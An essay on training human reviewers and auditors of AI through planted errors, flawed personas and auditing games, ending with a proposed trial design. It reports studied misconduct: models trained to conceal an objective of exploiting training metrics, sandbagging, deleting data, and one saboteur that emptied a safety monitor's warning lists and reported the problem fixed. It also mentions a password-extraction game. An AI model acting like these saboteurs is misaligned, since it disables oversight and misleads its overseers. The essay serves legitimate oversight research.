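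Practice with a flawed persona might lead reviewers to write more comments, but that wouldn't necessarily make their reviews better. The models also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Part of their higher catch rate may therefore be response bias, and a reviewer trained to match it could end up raising as many false alarms.

The contractors reviewed natural errors more thoroughly than planted ones, the opposite of what Pădurean and colleagues found with students and Mahmud found with AI reviewers. The way OpenAI chose the bugs probably explains this. A person had already caught the natural errors, while most of the planted ones had got past an AI critic at least once. A fair comparison would need natural errors that reviewers had missed, and these are hard to collect because somebody has to find them first.

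CriticGPT offers some evidence that practice on planted bugs helps with finding natural ones, though it is a model and not a person. An early version trained without planted bugs did much worse at finding both kinds. Training on planted bugs also produced a better critic of natural errors than a similar amount of ordinary ChatGPT training. But before the researchers added a search step that made its reviews longer, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If people learn similarly, a trainer who plants only a few types of error could teach reviewers to overlook the rest.

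Nobody knows whether planting bugs made the contractors better reviewers. The same pool of people planted bugs and reviewed code over several months, so OpenAI could have checked whether those who had planted more bugs went on to catch more. McAleese and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and they note that few long-term studies follow contractors who do this kind of work. One reason to expect some benefit is that the contractors had to explain each error, which seems to be what helps pupils learn from errors. But someone who plants a bug never has to search for it. Players of *Bad News* also spend their time making falsehoods, and their judgement improved little if at all.

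In the same study, some contractors edited reviews that CriticGPT had already written. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. A reviewer who works this way can miss bugs that the critic overlooked (omission errors) and accept bugs that it invented (commission errors). To prepare reviewers for this, the flawed persona would have to play the critic and make both kinds of mistake.

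### Learning what the job is

Before reviewers can practise finding errors, they may need to learn what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people to oversee an AI that graded student tests. All had graded tests in the subject before, some in programming and others in psychology. Each received 82 answers with the AI's marks and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check whether the marks were right, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

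Most participants started by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They couldn't finish this way, and many found it frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them return to "old habits of grading exams".

In a discussion afterwards, the participants proposed checking only some of the tests. They suggested looking at answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and students whom the AI might have failed by being too strict. These choices are sensible, but some participants also liked the idea of picking the tests that were easiest or most enjoyable to check. They asked for a clearer account of their responsibilities and of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. When they designed software for the job, two of the four groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark and included only a button for finishing the task.

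The workshops were small, and Faas and colleagues didn't count how many wrong marks people found, so regrading may have worked better than participants felt it did. Nobody can regrade 82 answers in 20 minutes, but regrading can be a good way to check a small sample, because reviewers form their own view before the AI's answer can influence them.

This exposes a weakness in the exercise with the data analyst at the online shop. The trainee has to judge all six answers, so she never practises choosing which ones to check. If her real job involves hundreds of answers a day, she should sometimes train with more answers than she can check, and find out afterwards whether she chose the right ones.

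### Red-teamers

Red-teamers can practise on targets built for the purpose. Security trainers have long used deliberately vulnerable applications, programs with known security flaws that learners can attack without harming anyone. Public prompt-attack games offer something similar for language models. In one called Gandalf, from the security company Lakera, the player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and the chatbot's defences get stronger with each level.

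Unlike the CriticGPT work, these games are exercises for people. The player finds out at once whether she has succeeded, which a reviewer of real outputs rarely does. But progress through the levels is a poor measure of how well she would do at work. She knows there is a password and that it can be obtained, whereas a red-teamer testing a new model has to decide which failures to look for and when to stop if she finds none. A player may also pass a level through patience or with hints from other players. Testing whether the game teaches anything useful would require giving players an unfamiliar model and comparing them with people who hadn't played.

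Models with planted behaviours could make more realistic targets. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them. One planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, while treating everyone else normally. A model with this behaviour would praise a weak plan from an Anthropic researcher but criticise the same plan from somebody else. Each reply can look normal on its own, so a trainee has to think of changing who is asking. The trainer already knows what the trainee should find.

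AI agents now do some of the red-teaming that people used to do. An agent that Anthropic developed to check its Claude 4 models holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. According to the 2025 announcement *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Where agents do most of the probing, people read and interpret the results, which is closer to model auditing.

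### Model auditors

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask people to find it without telling them what it is. This is very similar to practice with a flawed persona, but the purpose has been to test auditing methods.

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams look for a flaw that researchers had planted in a model. The flaw was an objective to exploit faults in how the model's training measured success, and the researchers had also trained the model to conceal it. Three of the teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The result shows that people can find a planted objective, but not that looking for it improved their skills. This kind of practice is also expensive, because people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise with the same model, so each new exercise needs a new one.

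*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to testing whether practice helps. A team of three or four people completed a practice round and received its results. In the next round, the team judged only one of five models correctly, or two once it had more tools. Those models were harder than the ones in the practice round, so we can't tell whether the practice helped.

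A professional auditor did much better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage. An AI agent tested the three saboteurs and two sound models in thousands of conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job when Anthropic audits new models, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

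He got all five right. Coin flips would do that one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but he was one person with a lot of experience. The saboteurs were also fairly blatant. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of them emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. This may well have stopped the crashes, but the monitor could no longer detect those signs.

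In its overall report, the AI agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two and usually flagged it in its notes on individual conversations, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A trainer could teach this habit by giving trainees a reassuring summary and some transcripts, one of which contradicts it. But the experiment had no novice auditors for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of Bowman's success came from experience.

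*AuditBench* has enough models for repeated practice. Its 14 planted behaviours include constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which makes four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total. A person could practise on some behaviours and be tested on others.

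So far, the auditor in the published tests has been an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. A trainer could use these results as a first guess at difficulty, then check it with people.

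The agent also made mistakes that a trainer might watch for in people. Some versions of it received summaries of conversations that another AI had already held with the model. With these summaries, its success rose from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts at detecting models that agree with users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 of 64 at detecting models that withhold information when a user might harm animals. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often and followed up suspicions that they had raised. It also misread evidence it had seen. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent misidentified this as flattery even though the summaries described it directly. The Berlin students who looked at the right readings without taking them in had a similar problem.

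*AuditBench* has two drawbacks as a training course. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so trainees would get no practice at recognising a model that has none. The scoring also allows ten guesses and counts an attempt as successful if any is right, which rewards an auditor for suspecting everything. A trainer would have to add models without planted behaviours and count false alarms, as Treutlein and colleagues did.

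Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they deliberately trained their models to show one narrow behaviour, which may make them easier to audit than a model that picked up a bad behaviour gradually during ordinary training. An auditor who practises on such models could become good at spotting tampering but still miss problems that nobody planted.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will require some employers to train overseers, but it doesn't say how well those overseers must perform. Its two most relevant articles apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or for grading students.

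Article 14 requires the company that provides an AI system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

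Neither article applies yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the law, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

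The Act also sets a duty for all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Article 4 originally required companies to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A company could probably meet the weaker requirement with a short course like the text Puppart and Aru tested, which did little to stop pupils accepting wrong answers.

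Awareness of automation bias is also an easy requirement to meet. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, a warning alone did not stop most students from overlooking the aid's first failure. An employer could hand out a similar warning and claim that its overseers were aware of the problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to set a clear standard for judging whether overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly complains that the rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the standards meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules, and it dealt with quality management.

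Articles 14 and 26 would cover somebody who checks an AI grader's marks, but they would not normally cover a red-teamer or model auditor who tests a general-purpose model before its release, or a programmer who reviews AI-written code for an online shop. So for most of the overseers discussed here, employers will decide for themselves whether to offer practice and whether to measure its effect.

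## How should such training be built, and how would one test it?

Nobody has tested a full course of practice on flawed personas with professional reviewers, so a trainer has to assemble one from findings about its parts. Suppose the online shop employs programmers to review patches (changes to existing code) that an AI agent writes. They could take two sessions of two hours each, a week apart, followed by short refreshers.

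### Collecting and sorting real errors

The trainer starts by collecting errors that the shop's agent has recently made. Old bugs from human-written code are a poor substitute. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) notes that earlier research found ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from those in human code.

Bug reports are the easiest source, but they cover only errors that somebody noticed. To find others, the trainer can run stricter tests on patches that reviewers have already approved. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how many errors this might find. On a public set of programming problems, 18.6% of the agent-written patches that passed the standard tests failed stricter ones.

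A correct patch can still fail a test. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels of 90 patches, they changed 11. Seven patches had failed only because the test demanded a detail that nobody had asked for, such as the wording of a message. A programmer should therefore compare each supposed error with the original request before it goes into the course.

If the organisation already uses an AI reviewer, the course should favour errors that the AI reviewer misses. There would be many to choose from. When Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models at three levels of effort, every combination accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

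Next, the trainer sorts the errors by kind. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful scheme. The researchers looked for false claims in the written reasoning of coding agents during 400 attempts to solve programming problems, and traced two thirds of the 188 incorrect patches to such claims. The table gives the share of each kind in a sample of false claims the researchers confirmed, with invented examples from the shop.

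| Kind | Share | The agent's claim | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | 53% | The checkout runs every discount rule | It runs only the rules on a list |
| Overgeneralisation | 25% | All prices include tax | Prices for business customers don't |
| Misreference | 11% | The customer's age is in `user.age` | The shop stores only a birth year |
| Omission | 11% | The returns table records refunds | Another table records refunds to gift cards |

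The shares are only a first guess at how often to use each kind, because most false claims did no harm. In the failed attempts, about one in 26 false claims led to a traceable defect. The shop should replace these figures with counts of its own errors. No study has tested whether sorting errors this way helps reviewers learn.

### Building the exercises

The trainer builds one persona for each kind of error. The persona that misstates how code works might be asked to cap discounts at 50%. It writes a correct rule but doesn't add it to the list of rules the checkout runs, and claims that the checkout will run it automatically. The code looks fine, but a trainee who tries an order with a 60% discount will find that the cap doesn't work.

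To keep the errors close to natural ones, the trainer can have a model rewrite working code, then keep the versions that fail. People preferred this method in *SWE-at-Scale*. She decides on the error and the persona's replies in advance, because models playing a learner tend to drop their mistakes when challenged. A second programmer then tries to find the error, and a few untrained reviewers also try so that she can see how hard it is to find.

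In the first session, trainees meet the personas one at a time. In the second, they review the personas' patches unlabeled and in random order, because people reviewing a real agent's work don't know in advance which kind of mistake it will make. The course needs all four kinds because the Berlin students became warier only of the function that had failed. The last few patches contain natural errors, so the trainer can see early whether the skill transfers.

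Some of the sound patches should look suspicious. Wang and colleagues found at least one false claim in the reasoning behind 97% of the attempts that solved the problem. A reviewer who rejects a patch whenever she catches the agent in a mistake would therefore reject a lot of good code. In one exercise, the persona could say something false about a part of the shop's code that the patch doesn't use. The trainee should notice the mistake and approve the patch anyway.

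About half the patches in the first session could be flawed, falling to one in five by the end of the second. The high starting rate gives trainees more errors to learn from, and Wolfe and colleagues' luggage experiments suggest that seeing frequent targets for a while keeps people willing to report rare ones. The lower rate is closer to what agents produce. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) judged 26% of the test-passing patches in one collection to be wrong and could not determine whether another 37% were correct, a somewhat worse rate than Shen and colleagues report. Both rates come from benchmark problems, so the shop should use its own rate if it knows it. Nobody has compared different error rates in training for reviewers.

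### Verdicts, reasons and feedback

The trainee approves or rejects each patch and writes down her reason before she learns the answer. The reason shows whether she found the error or rejected the patch on a hunch. Writing it might also help her learn, since pupils seem to benefit from explaining why a step is wrong. But in Leder and colleagues' study, people who had to name the trick in a false post did no better than those who only rated it.

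Feedback should probably make trainees work out some of the correction themselves. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. When people made a mistake, some saw the right answer, some also read a general explanation, and some read an explanation of their own mistake as well. For the rest, a chatbot asked questions that led them to correct the mistake themselves. The chatbot group later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems than the people who had read explanations. Explanations of a person's own mistake were no better than general ones, and neither was reliably better than the right answer alone.

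The questions also lengthened the session from about 7 minutes to 13, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice. They gave no advantage on problems that went beyond what people had practised. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that help with the search matters. After a trainee misses the discount error, the tutor could ask her how the checkout decides which rules to run. If she is still stuck after a few questions, the tutor could show her the list.

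The timing of the feedback seems to matter much less. *ManyClasses 1*, an experiment in 38 college classes, compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback a few days later and found almost no average difference. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review, reports that delayed feedback often works better in laboratories and immediate feedback in classrooms, perhaps because busy students ignore feedback that arrives late.

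*Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve medical students' performance* (Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment closer to reviewing. Ninety-four medical students diagnosed four patients with jaundice and gave their reasons. One group learned the right diagnosis after each case, another after all four, and a third not at all. A week later, on new patients with the same diseases, the groups scored 91%, 90% and 82%, respectively. On patients with different diseases, the feedback made no detectable difference, which is another reason for the training to cover every kind of error.

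The trainer can therefore give feedback whenever it is convenient. In the first session, feedback after each patch makes sense because the trainee still remembers what she checked. In the second, feedback could wait until the end of a batch, which is more like real work, where she doesn't learn straight away how she is doing.

### How soon the training fades

Evidence on how quickly the benefits of training fade comes from other skills, and it varies widely. People who practised judging headlines in a study by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues had no detectable benefit left after a month. Staff at one organisation were still better at recognising phishing emails four months after a course, but not after six. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept an estimated 68% of their reduction in errors a year later, with a plausible range of 25% to 92%.

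The most encouraging result comes from training people to spot AI-generated faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) taught people to notice flaws such as misshapen teeth and overly smooth skin. Five months later, they found no significant decline in accuracy among the 342 of the original 524 people who returned, though those who returned may have been keener than the rest. Lessons about a particular image generator generally produced larger gains than lessons about AI-generated faces as a whole, which supports updating the course when the shop changes models.

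A reasonable plan is a half-hour refresher every four months, and another whenever the shop switches to a new model. The refresher for a new model needs errors collected from that model, so it can't happen on the day of the switch. In the meantime, reviewers can practise checks that work on any model, such as placing a test order.

### What trainees should know

Trainees should know that the personas make deliberate errors, but not how many or where. No study compares telling reviewers about the errors with keeping them secret. Secrecy might make the practice more like real work, but the feedback would reveal that the errors were planted after the first batch. Secrecy could also teach reviewers to suspect a trap in their real work, as one of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did. However, trainees who are told will be more alert in training than they are at work, so their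 course scores will probably overstate how well they review at work.

### Whether to plant errors in live work

Airports mix fictional threats in with real bags, and a software company could slip flawed patches into its reviewers' normal queue in the same way. This would show how well reviewers do when they aren't expecting a test. Such tests needn't wear them out. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15-month trial of fake phishing emails, and that the company could handle the extra work. But the training attached to the fake emails didn't make employees harder to fool.

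The stronger objection is that a planted bug, unlike a fictional bomb, can do real harm. If a reviewer approves it and the safeguards fail, customers get the faulty code. The shop can get most of the benefit more safely by starting some shifts with a few planted errors in a separate copy of its code. A second reviewer can measure performance in live work by rechecking a random sample of approved patches. Any natural errors found this way can be used in the next version of the course.

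Whichever method the shop uses, it shouldn't judge reviewers on their hit rate alone. Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if they catch too few fictional threats. A reviewer under a similar rule could protect herself by rejecting everything.

### How the training could do harm

Trainees may learn to recognise the trainer's style instead of how to find errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 images containing fictional threats. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. To reduce the problem, the shop can have several people and models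 produce the errors. It can also ask experienced reviewers to glance at patches and guess which are flawed. If they do much better than chance, the errors have a recognisable style.

Training often causes blanket distrust, but it doesn't have to. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe an earlier course that made people nearly 20 percentage points more accurate on AI-generated faces but 5 points less accurate on real ones. Their own half-hour lesson for 32 American intelligence analysts raised overall accuracy by 9 points from 72%, mainly because the analysts became better at recognising real photographs. This might be because the lesson warned them not to rely on any single clue. But every analyst took the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first set of images.

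A trainee might also remember the persona's false statements as true. The statistics learners who used Li and colleagues' faulty chatbot did far worse on the practice problems, but they had no trainer to correct the errors afterwards. McLaren and colleagues' pupils, who corrected errors and received feedback, did better than the comparison group a week later, which suggests that corrected errors needn't do lasting damage. The trainer should still make sure that everyone sees every answer before leaving a session, and should avoid false claims about the shop's most dangerous systems, such as wrong instructions for deleting customer records.

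Practice can also make people overconfident. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing exercises in a company, found that the exercises could cause overconfidence and misunderstanding. Showing reviewers their results on natural errors, which will probably be worse than those on planted ones, might help prevent overconfidence.

Finally, a planted error could spread beyond the exercises. Someone might copy a useful-looking function from an exercise into the shop's website, or the exercises might end up in the data used to train a later coding model. The shop should keep the exercises in a separate repository that cannot send code to the live site, and record every planted error so it can search for them later. No study reports how often planted errors spread this way.

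### Designing the trial

A trial would randomly assign individual reviewers to four groups. All of them read a one-page warning about the agent's errors.

| Group | Training | Display during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed personas | The four-hour course | Ordinary |
| Sound examples | Four hours reviewing sound patches, with advice on how to verify each one | Ordinary |
| Warning only | None | Ordinary |
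| Interface change | None | Shorter explanations that express uncertainty |

The second group shows whether four hours of any reviewing would have worked as well. It can't be the only comparison, because reviewing flawless patches for four hours may teach people that the agent is always right. If the course beat this group but not the group that only read a warning, its only advantage might be that it didn't teach people to overtrust the agent.

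The fourth group tests whether the shop could get the same benefit without training anybody. It combines shorter replies with expressions of uncertainty, which Li and colleagues tested separately in their 2026 study. Each change helped learners avoid some of the chatbot's errors, but shorter replies did not lead them to consult other sources more often, and Li and colleagues concluded that the expressions of uncertainty needed to be more credible. A warning attached to every patch doesn't identify which one is wrong, so this group might also reject more of the sound patches.

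Everyone then reviews 30 patches written by a newer model than the one whose errors were used to design the course. Ten contain natural errors that no trainee has seen, and the other twenty are sound. Everyone also reviews five patches with planted errors, which are scored separately. If trained reviewers catch more planted errors but no more natural ones, the course taught a skill that did not transfer to natural errors. If they catch no more of either kind, the course taught them little.

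Several details could ruin the test:

- **Wrong labels.** Two programmers should agree that each flawed patch breaks the original request. Even after Shen and colleagues had corrected their labels, they thought that 32 of the 55 wrong patches might have failed tests of something the request did not require.
- **Easy patches.** *Deliberate Error-Based Learning in Dental Radiography* found no significant advantage for deliberate errors over ordinary teaching, but more than 90% of the students' X-ray images were already acceptable before the training. The trainer should try the test on other reviewers first and drop errors that nearly everyone catches.
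- **Unequal tests.** Everybody takes a second test five months later. Half should get set A first and set B later, and the other half the reverse, as in Kamali and colleagues' experiment.
- **Lucky rejections.** A rejection should count as a hit only if the reviewer's reason identifies a real defect. The trial should also report the results without this rule.

Ten of the 30 main patches are flawed, a higher proportion than reviewers would see at work, so the test will probably overstate their hit rates. If only one in twenty were flawed, each person would have to review 200 patches to see ten errors.

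### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose untrained reviewers catch 44% of the errors, like the experts in the EduPanel study, and the shop wants to know whether the course raises this to 60%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With the usual 5% threshold for chance, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

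n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.44 and p₂ is 0.60. This gives 7.84 × 0.4864 / 0.0256, or about 149.

Ten judgements by one person are not independent, however, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements. Each group therefore needs 283 judgements, or 29 people judging ten flawed patches each. The 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot should check.

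Errors can be clustered too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects, running each reviewer three times on every case. One reviewer found 22 of 24 defects and another found 14, which seemed unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). But once Kwon allowed for there being only eight different cases, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0625). If every person in the shop's trial judged the same ten errors, the result might likewise depend on those ten. It would be better to draw each person's ten from a stock of sixty or more.

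False alarms need their own calculation because their starting rate is lower, each person judges more sound patches than flawed ones, and the question is different. The shop wants to know whether hits increased, but it also wants evidence that false alarms had no important increase. A small trial that finds no increase doesn't provide that evidence. The table assumes that each person judges ten flawed and twenty sound patches, again with a correlation of 0.1.

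| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise in hits from 44% to 60% | 29 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because there are three comparisons | 38 |
| Detect 60% against 52%, if the comparison group also improves | about 114 |
| Detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20% | 29 |
| Rule out a rise in false alarms of 5 points, if the true rate stays at 10% | 82 |

The last figure could be too low. Some people are more suspicious than others about everything, which would make false alarms from the same person more correlated. If that correlation were 0.2, the trial would need 136 people per group.

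The test after five months requires recruiting even more people, because some won't return. If the same share returned as in Guo and colleagues' study, the shop would have to recruit 126 people per group to have 82 left, or 504 in all. At ten minutes a patch, the first test alone would take them nearly 3,000 hours in total. That is far more than one online shop could manage, but several large employers together, or a government institute, could do it.

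A cheaper first step is a pilot with 38 people per group and no second test. It could detect a large rise in how many natural errors participants catch, and it would measure the correlations that have to be assumed in the full trial's design.
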